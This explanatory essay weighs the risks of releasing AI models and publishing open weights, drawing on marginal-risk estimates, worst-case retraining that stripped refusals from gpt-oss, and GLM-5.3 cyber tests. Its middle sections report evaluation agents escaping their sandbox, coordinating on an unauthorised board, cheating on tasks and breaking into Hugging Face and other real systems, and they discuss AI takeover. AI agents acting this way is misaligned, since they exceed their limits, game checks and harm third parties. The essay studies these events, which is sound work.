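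If responsibility depended only on who had control at the time of the harm, a developer could escape it by publishing the weights. Buytaert avoids this by treating the release as a decision the developer controls. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of the later harm the developer should answer for. His example of a bar suggests that the share could be large. In many US states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, even though the customer also made a choice. Unlike a bartender, who can see the customer, a developer can't tell what each downloader intends, so any particular misuse is harder to foresee. But the developer chose a method of distribution that prevents it from checking.

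Buytaert still thinks governments should rarely block a release. He would first want clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous.

### Which kinds of release the argument counts against

A model can be released to different degrees, and the argument is stronger against some than others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for arrangements in which people use a model only through an interface the developer controls.

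Mythos Preview is an example of structured access. Anthropic offered it through a programme for defending important software, with launch partners including Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. The programme had roughly 50 partners in April 2026, and Anthropic announced about 150 more on 2 June, in fields such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first group had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

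Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models at this level. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking or dangerous biology. It also released Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small vetted group (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

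The release argument gives little reason to object to the partners' access. Anthropic chose the partners, restricted what they could do and could cut them off. They were also repairing flaws that attackers might otherwise have exploited, so their access may have reduced the danger overall. The argument applies much more strongly to Fable 5, because it had an enormous number of users and preventing misuse depended mainly on the safeguards. It would apply most strongly if Anthropic had published the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also treats downloadable weights as the main boundary.

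This ranking is not fixed, though. A public service with poor safeguards could be more dangerous than an open-weight model that only a few laboratories can afford to run. And the number of users affects the danger only when the model has a worrying capability. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of what it could do, and a model that was no help to attackers would not have needed such restrictions, however many people had it.

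OpenAI had tried releasing a model in stages in 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it introduced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text in a similar style, and expressed concern that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam. In February it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. In May it published a larger version and gave selected partners the two largest. In August it published a version about half the full size and planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or malicious use gave it reason to change course. It published the full model in November.

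Each of these stages was irreversible because OpenAI was publishing weights. But it could still stop before releasing each more capable version, including the full model, and the smaller versions gave it some evidence for deciding whether to continue.

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model. This is weak evidence that staged release worked, since the model might have done little harm anyway. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

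Other groups were meanwhile catching up. OpenAI had recognised in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model before it was public. Some of them also chose staged release, but OpenAI could not make them. Anthropic faced the same limit with Mythos Preview, expecting many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A developer can decide who gets its own model, but the danger added by releasing it depends partly on what people can already get elsewhere.

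## How much risk the publication of weights adds

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for estimating marginal risk, or how much a release adds to existing risk, because most studies of misuse had not compared open models with the tools people already had. The method goes step by step, and the waterworks firm's pump model can serve as an example:

1. Name a specific threat. Here, a saboteur uses a software flaw to cut off a town's water. "Cyber risk" would be too vague to measure.
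2. Estimate the risk without the model, given existing tools and defences. Suppose saboteurs make ten attempts a year and 2% succeed, partly because many pumping stations have hand-operated valves. That is 0.2 successful attacks a year.
3. Estimate what the model adds. Suppose that after release there are fifteen attempts a year and 4% succeed. That is 0.6 successful attacks, or 0.4 more than before.
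4. Allow for new defences. Engineers have the model too, and if their repairs bring the success rate back down to 2%, the release adds only 0.1 attacks a year. If the repairs bring it down to 1%, there are 0.15 attacks a year, fewer than before the release.
5. State the uncertainty. Police records might support the figure of ten attempts, but fifteen is a guess. Nobody knows how quickly small waterworks would make the repairs, and that could decide whether the release adds risk or removes it.

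### What to compare a model with

Publishing the pump model adds almost nothing if saboteurs can already download an equally good model, but it may add a lot if they have only a search engine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing an open-weight model with both existing tools and closed models, but acknowledges that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* warns that results can mislead because a shared baseline is often hard to establish.

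The right baseline for judging the risk that published weights add is what an attacker can actually get out of existing models, which may be much less than those models can do. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an older closed model. But Anthropic can close the account of a customer who uses Opus 4.6 for an attack, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attacks. Publishing GLM-5.2's weights could therefore add risk even though its capabilities weren't new.

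### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Other developers had usually tested how often an open-weight model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests cover only the released version, which attackers can retrain.

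The researchers therefore retrained the model themselves, first to remove its refusals and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They had in mind an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. After retraining, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its general abilities were largely intact.

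They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below High too.

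In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining.

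The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon.

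Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what models could do. They acknowledge that their estimates are noisy. They did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

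The comparison with o3 has another weakness. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. Most people would get much less from o3, so a retrained gpt-oss that only matched that version could still give many of them something new.

We can learn little from these results about the much stronger open-weight models of 2026, but the method is still useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, now treats worst-case testing as necessary before an open-weight release.

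### When each release adds only a little

Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually raise capabilities to a dangerous level without a clear jump in any one release. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises saboteurs' success rate by no more than one percentage point over the best open-weight model so far. Twenty developers publish models one after another, and each model adds half a point. Every release passes because the earlier ones have raised the baseline, yet together they take the success rate from 2% to 12%. At fifteen attempts a year, that is 1.5 more successful attacks a year.

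In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for hacking. CAISI found that Kimi K3, which followed in July, was better, and it judged GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, the most capable so far. Comparing each model only with the one before would have missed part of the change since June.

One remedy is to compare every model with what was available on a fixed date, and another is to set an absolute limit on capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers periodically review whether accumulated gains should change the threshold for release. But it also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. Because that frontier keeps moving, a model well behind it in 2028 could qualify for lighter checks even if it is more dangerous than anything available in 2026. The framework also says that developers should suspend a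 release that crosses certain "red lines", which matter more as the frontier advances.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers who each turn up the current on a thousand victims by a tiny amount. No torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, but together they cause agony. In another case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

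The case of the twenty releases doesn't strictly require Parfit's principle, because each release adds about 0.075 expected attacks a year. This harm is small but real, and ignoring it is a mistake in arithmetic. The principle is needed when two developers publish equally dangerous models on the same morning. Each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, but the attacks that follow would not have happened if neither had published.

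A release that belongs to a series isn't always wrong under Parfit's principle. The same twenty models may also help engineers repair thousands of pumps, and the set as a whole may then do more good than harm. Parfit also defines the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Suppose a second developer publishes a model only because a first has already published an equally dangerous one. The first could have prevented the harm alone, because the second would then have kept its model private, so on Parfit's test the second is not part of the group.

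Developers may also say that someone else would have released a similar model anyway. Marginal risk compares a release with what people can already do, whereas this excuse compares it with what they would have been able to do later without the release. Even if the prediction is right, the release may bring the danger forward. If the release adds 0.4 attacks a year, and a rival would have published an equally capable model four months later, the developer is still responsible for about 0.13 extra attacks.

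The months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones also matter for defence. AISI describes this lag as a period in which people with access to the best closed systems can prepare, and each early release shortens it. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, that expectation may be correct only because they all share it.

A developer may be wrong to publish a dangerous model's weights even if someone else is certain to release a more capable model the next day. A hired killer isn't excused because the client had a second killer ready. The excuse is stronger when publishing also does some good. If a dangerous model is coming anyway, a developer might publish a slightly safer one first, hoping that people will use it instead.

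### Whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers

Marginal risk depends on how attackers and defenders use the same model, which was the main point of dispute in the summer of 2026. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. They acknowledged that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also thought that open weights let many separate teams find and fix security flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders may not notice when those models go wrong.

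Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers by broadening access. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

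The signatories did not use the word "necessarily", but wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Their argument still requires that defenders gain more than attackers, or that the benefits of cheaper and more competitive AI outweigh the harm from additional attacks. They also asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, while Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The two positions would conflict if a capable open-weight model failed such a test.

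Amodei wants tests before release to determine who benefits more, but tests can answer only part of that question. They can show that a model is able to write a working attack on a pump, but not how many people will want to carry one out or how long a small waterworks will take to install the fix.

The case for defenders is strongest in software, where someone who finds a flaw can fix it and send the fix to everyone. Even there, defenders have to block every way in, because an attacker needs only one. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. Mistakes by current AI tools also hurt defenders more, because a hospital can't let an unreliable program rewrite its systems, while a criminal whose attack fails can try again.

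Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years. His example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. A vaccine researcher can use the same model as the attacker, but people still have to manufacture the vaccine and inject it. The letter's argument about attackers and defenders concerns cybersecurity and gives little reason to expect the same balance in biology.

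Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in is the best-known example in the letter's favour. According to CBS News, the guardrails on closed models had misclassified the company's attempt to reverse-engineer the attack as an attack. A company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply for special access, and Hugging Face could run an open-weight model immediately. But this single case doesn't show that defenders benefit more than attackers, who also benefit from models that don't refuse. Developers of closed models could also have prevented the problem by approving security teams in advance.

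Z.ai thinks such approval leaves out too many people. In CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few closed providers. It promised to audit selected open-source projects. It also planned to restrict GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, which is hard to reconcile with letting everyone download the weights.

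Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells the processors that run open-weight models, Hugging Face hosts them, and signatories such as Meta and Mistral have published their own. Software companies like Box and ServiceNow benefit from cheaper models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that the company was considering a stock-market listing when it criticised GLM-5.3. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that leaders of closed laboratories portray their open competitors as inherently risky. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. These interests are a good reason to prefer evidence from outsiders.

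### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too.

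In ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) also describes an experiment in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from public information about known flaws. This took twenty minutes of human attention and cost $20.40.

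For marginal risk, comparing GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models matters more than comparing it with Mythos. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos at 6%, while Tom's Hardware reports 0% for the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.3's lead over those two models rests on only four successes. If GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were equally good and had four successes between them in 100 tasks each, the chance that all four were GLM-5.3's would be about 6%.

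The ExploitBench results are better evidence of a jump. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the benchmark's 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might be greater than the threat. GLM-5.3's 50 complete attacks weaken that conclusion, though Anthropic may have run the benchmark under different conditions.

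Other testers have also found GLM-5.3 capable. CAISI published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic did. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks. So even readers who distrust Anthropic's motives have good reason to believe that GLM-5.3 advanced what people can do with open weights.

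How much harm this adds is much less clear. Fasano and colleagues ran their tests on isolated systems, so the results don't show how many criminals have used GLM-5.3 or how many flaws defenders have fixed with it. Tom's Hardware notes that running a version without refusals takes enormous computing power, though a criminal group could rent it.

### Weighing deaths against safety research

A release that adds risk may still be justified if its benefits are large enough. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). That benefit is hard to compare with a number of cyberattacks.

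In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing their weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where no such model has open weights and closed models have good safeguards against this misuse. If closed models have poor safeguards, would-be terrorists can already get help from them, so open weights add fewer deaths.

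Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts Covid's death toll at around 30 million, and thinks that open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.3 percentage points, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than Covid. He emphasises that the estimate is very uncertain, especially because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are.

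At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. He still thinks publishing weights is probably worth it, because it could reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humans. Researchers outside the big companies can retrain open-weight models and study their internals, and the public learns more about what AI can do.

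This conclusion depends on how dangerous he thinks future AI is. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, averaged over all possibilities. With eight billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Publication would only have to lower that figure by one part in 16,000 to prevent as many deaths as a year of open weights causes. Someone who expected 1.6 million deaths from future AI would need publication to prevent more than 6% of them, which is much harder to believe.

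Greenblatt does not advocate publishing such models, since the deaths would be a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain. But he thinks that people who worry mainly about a takeover should not campaign against publication at this level of capability. He would probably oppose open weights for models that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The case for publication would also be weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

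One commenter on his post doubted that safety researchers get much out of the largest open-weight models. The commenter wrote that they had hardly used the full versions of DeepSeek's models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is typical, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which will take longer to become useful to a bioterrorist. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain, but expected researchers to move to somewhat bigger models over time.

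## The argument that a capability is dangerous as soon as it exists

Marginal risk measures what publication adds, so it leaves out any harm a model can do without being published. On the capability view, that is a serious omission. A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, and the developer can put it to harmful use. Someone can leak or steal the weights. Others can build a similar model, either by training it on the first one's answers or because they now know that such a model is possible. The argument is that nobody can reliably prevent all of this, so the danger begins as soon as the capability exists.

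### Harm during training and testing

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent (a copy of a model that can run programs by itself) has to break into a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

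The agents got out anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

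OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though the company found no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

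All this achieved nothing, even for the agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had found a way to get correct answers by cheating. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would reject those answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

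Anthropic then looked for similar cases in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were set up wrongly and did have it. Four of the runs hit the same company, where the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, including one at a security company. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that its target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, and none of the three organisations had noticed.

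These cases are strong evidence against the claim that a model is dangerous only once its developer distributes it. They also complicate the idea that oversight ends at release. Both companies had removed safeguards for the tests, and both think the protections on their public services would have caught or blocked what happened. In that respect, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in public use.

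About one run in 23,500 failed in Anthropic's tests. Developers run so many tests that even rare failures will happen, as Filan's argument about repeated use would suggest. But this rate is a poor guide to future tests, because four of the six failed runs used the same exercise and the same faulty set-up.

Anthropic thinks its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' aims. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is similarly sceptical that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The capability view doesn't depend on volition either, because a model that can break into companies needs only a task that rewards breaking in and a working internet connection to do harm.

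But the same models could not have reached anyone outside if the machines had really been offline. The incidents show that running a capable model can be dangerous before release, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is dangerous as soon as it exists.

### Use by the developer

Amodei worries most about a developer that does harm on purpose. In Anthropic's reply to the open letter, he wrote that authoritarian governments might build better models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. It would make no difference whether those models had open weights. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army for drones and to its security ministry for surveillance.

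Handing a model to an army is arguably a release to a few users, but the danger comes from what those users' supervisors want. Release was supposed to be dangerous because it adds users and removes oversight, and here there are few users, who may be very closely supervised. If the army trained the model itself, there would be no release at all. Publishing the weights might even help, since the army's opponents could then use the same tools, which is part of why Seger defends open models as a check on concentrated power.

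Amodei is describing a model that could exist, but nobody has found one. He also has a stake in the remedies he proposes. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that chip controls, mandatory testing and action against copying all favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Still, states have long used secret technology for surveillance and war, and it would be surprising if they made an exception for AI.

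A developer's own use of a model can also matter, even when the developer means no harm. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The models behind the acceleration are unreleased. In interviews and informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

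Faster research isn't a harm in itself, but it makes the capabilities of later models arrive sooner. The speedup is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who calls the internal models dangerous is therefore mostly talking about what they will help to build.

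### Leaks and theft

Keeping a file secret takes constant effort, and a single failure is enough to make it public. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller models on laptops.

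The leak seems to have done little serious harm, mainly because the models couldn't do much that was dangerous. It is also imperfect evidence for the capability view, because Meta had already given the weights to outsiders, which meant more people could leak them than if they had never left the company.

Thieves, however, have more reason to steal weights they can't get any other way. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. The July attack suggests that AI agents could eventually steal weights too. OpenAI has tightened access to its weights since its agents took over a research cluster, although Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that Claude had tried to copy itself out.

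Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance of being stolen each year. Over ten years, the chance of theft is about 18%. If ten developers hold similar models and face independent risks, the chance that at least one model is stolen within ten years is about 87%.

A theft adds much less danger once people can download an equally good model, so the apparent near-certainty of theft overstates the danger. Hardly anyone would bother to steal a ten-year-old model. If open-weight models catch up after six months, the relevant risk is a successful theft within those six months, which has only about a 10% chance of happening across all ten developers. Theft is therefore a greater worry for a model that nobody else can match for years, such as one that relies on a secret training method.

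### Copying and imitation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train a small LLaMA model to follow instructions. They spent less than $600, and the result, called Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in their first tests.

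OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, fear of distillation is one reason the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but no closer.

Distillation works only if the copier can get answers from the original model. A closed model offered to the public provides them, and a careless partner could too, but the copier can't get them from a model that only its developer's staff can use. So distillation shows that closed models can spread, but not that a model is dangerous merely because it exists.

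People can also imitate a model they have never used. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an example. The researchers' small American company had a model that proposed molecules for new medicines and normally marked down any it predicted would be toxic. As an exercise for a conference on the misuse of science, they made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of these molecules, and turning a predicted poison into a usable weapon would take much more work. They did not release the model.

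The researchers did report that their experiment had worked. They had relied largely on public data and freely available software, so other specialists could attempt the same thing without the original model's weights. They wrote that they could erase the molecules, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

This is a problem for the capability view, because if the danger comes from other people learning what is possible, it comes from the news about the model and not from the model. Keeping the weights and telling nobody would have avoided the danger, while deleting them after publishing the paper would have done almost nothing to reduce it.

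Anthropic used similar reasoning to defend its redactions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that revealing exactly what is speeding up the company's research could show others how to speed up theirs. He also calls the information commercially sensitive, which would be a reason to withhold it even if it were harmless. Some of it is already public, since any rival can learn from METR's main finding that using AI for research is worth a large investment.

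### Weights that nobody runs

Suppose a developer trains a model that could help an amateur cause an epidemic, then stores the weights on a single disconnected drive locked in a vault and never runs the model again. OpenAI did something a little like this after the July attack, when it quarantined the weights of the internal research model.

A model in a vault can't break into anything or do other harm unless someone takes it out and runs it, perhaps a thief or a later manager with different plans for it. On the strictest version of the capability view, the model is still just as dangerous there as it would be on a public website.

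Let q be the chance that someone runs the model in a given year, and h the expected number of deaths if they do. The expected number of deaths each year is then qh. If h is 10,000 and q is one in 1,000, this comes to ten deaths a year. If the developer makes the vault more secure and so reduces q to one in 10,000, it comes to one death a year, even though the weights are the same.

Suppose the developer encrypts the drive and destroys the only key. The weights still exist in scrambled form, but if nobody can ever unscramble them, q is zero and they pose no danger. Suppose instead that the developer erases the weights but keeps the training data, the code and the computers, and could make the model again in three months for $100 million. The model no longer exists, but someone might still remake and run it, so the erased model could be more dangerous than the encrypted one.

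A model's existence matters because it makes the model more likely to be run. Training a powerful model takes months and a lot of money, while running one takes some rented processors and a few minutes of setup. Once the weights exist, a thief or a new government can skip training, which is the hardest step. That is a good reason to treat the end of training as a turning point, even if the model then stays locked away for years.

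How worried we should be about model weights locked in a vault depends on who can open it. A defender of the strict view can still say that the danger is intrinsic to the weights, but that isn't enough to judge how worried to be.

The vault example also leaves out that current models run many times during training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts the weights according to the results. OpenAI's agents were misbehaving in training by May. One that needed a missing file left a note asking whether other agents had it, which started the first message board. A developer that locks its weights away on the day training ends has therefore already taken some of the risk.

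### The last stocks of smallpox

Governments have argued for decades about another stored danger, the smallpox virus, which nobody admits to wanting to use. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last authorised samples, and WHO's member states have repeatedly put off destroying them.

People who want to destroy the smallpox samples fear that the virus will escape or that someone will steal it, though they don't claim that it is hurting anyone while frozen. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker died of smallpox after working in a University of Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room at a US government research campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.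 Tests showed that some of the virus was still alive.

People who want to keep the samples argue that scientists need live virus to develop vaccines, drugs and tests in case the disease returns from a hidden stock. Destroying the samples would also achieve less than it once would have, because by 2018 a Canadian team had built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. That knowledge would remain, just as the drug company's published result would have remained if its model had been deleted.

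Both sides of the dispute over keeping smallpox virus are arguing about the chance of an escape and the value of the research. The same questions apply to stored model weights, though the answers may differ. Theft of a model is harder to notice, because inspectors can count vials, whereas someone can copy a file and leave the original in place. But an escaped virus spreads from person to person by itself, while a large stolen model needs expensive computers to run. Locking up a model is also likely to prevent more useful work, since hardly anyone outside a few laboratories has a use for smallpox, but a model that finds security flaws can help thousands of companies fix them.

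### The case against building

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that once someone has built a sufficiently powerful model, it will be too late to prevent disaster. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans at almost every kind of thinking. They argue that training will almost certainly give a superintelligence aims that nobody chose and that are incompatible with human survival, and that it would escape any containment its developer had built. The first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. They therefore want an international agreement to stop development.

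If they are right, it makes little difference whether a company publishes a superintelligence or keeps it on its own servers. The distinction between a model existing and running also matters much less. The danger would still begin when the model ran, but training involves running it, and securing the model afterwards would not help if it had already escaped.

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, applies this way of thinking to the dispute over open weights. It argues that the urgent danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. Current open-weight models aren't intelligent enough to start this process and can't work unaided for long enough. Smaller laboratories also lack the computing power. The models inside the leading companies are much further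 along, and their lead is probably growing. danielms, who discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, concludes that governments should stop frontier development and need not ban open weights to do so.

METR's findings support part of this. Anthropic's unreleased models are speeding up the company's research, which is presumably how recursive self-improvement would begin. But human researchers still direct the work, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

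The post is much less useful to someone worried about hackers and terrorists, because they don't need a model that can improve itself. An open-weight model some months behind the frontier may be enough for them. Stopping only the leading companies wouldn't stop open-weight models from catching up. If those companies stopped tomorrow, people might be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones by the following summer. Any halt that governments could not verify would also fail to stop Amodei's secret military model.

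In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander agrees that nobody, including the big companies, yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the right aims, so hobbyists would not be ruining a situation that was under control. If the companies solved that problem, he thinks their lead of about six months would give well-behaved closed models time to help people prepare for dangerous open ones. He therefore considers open weights a secondary threat whether or not the companies succeed.

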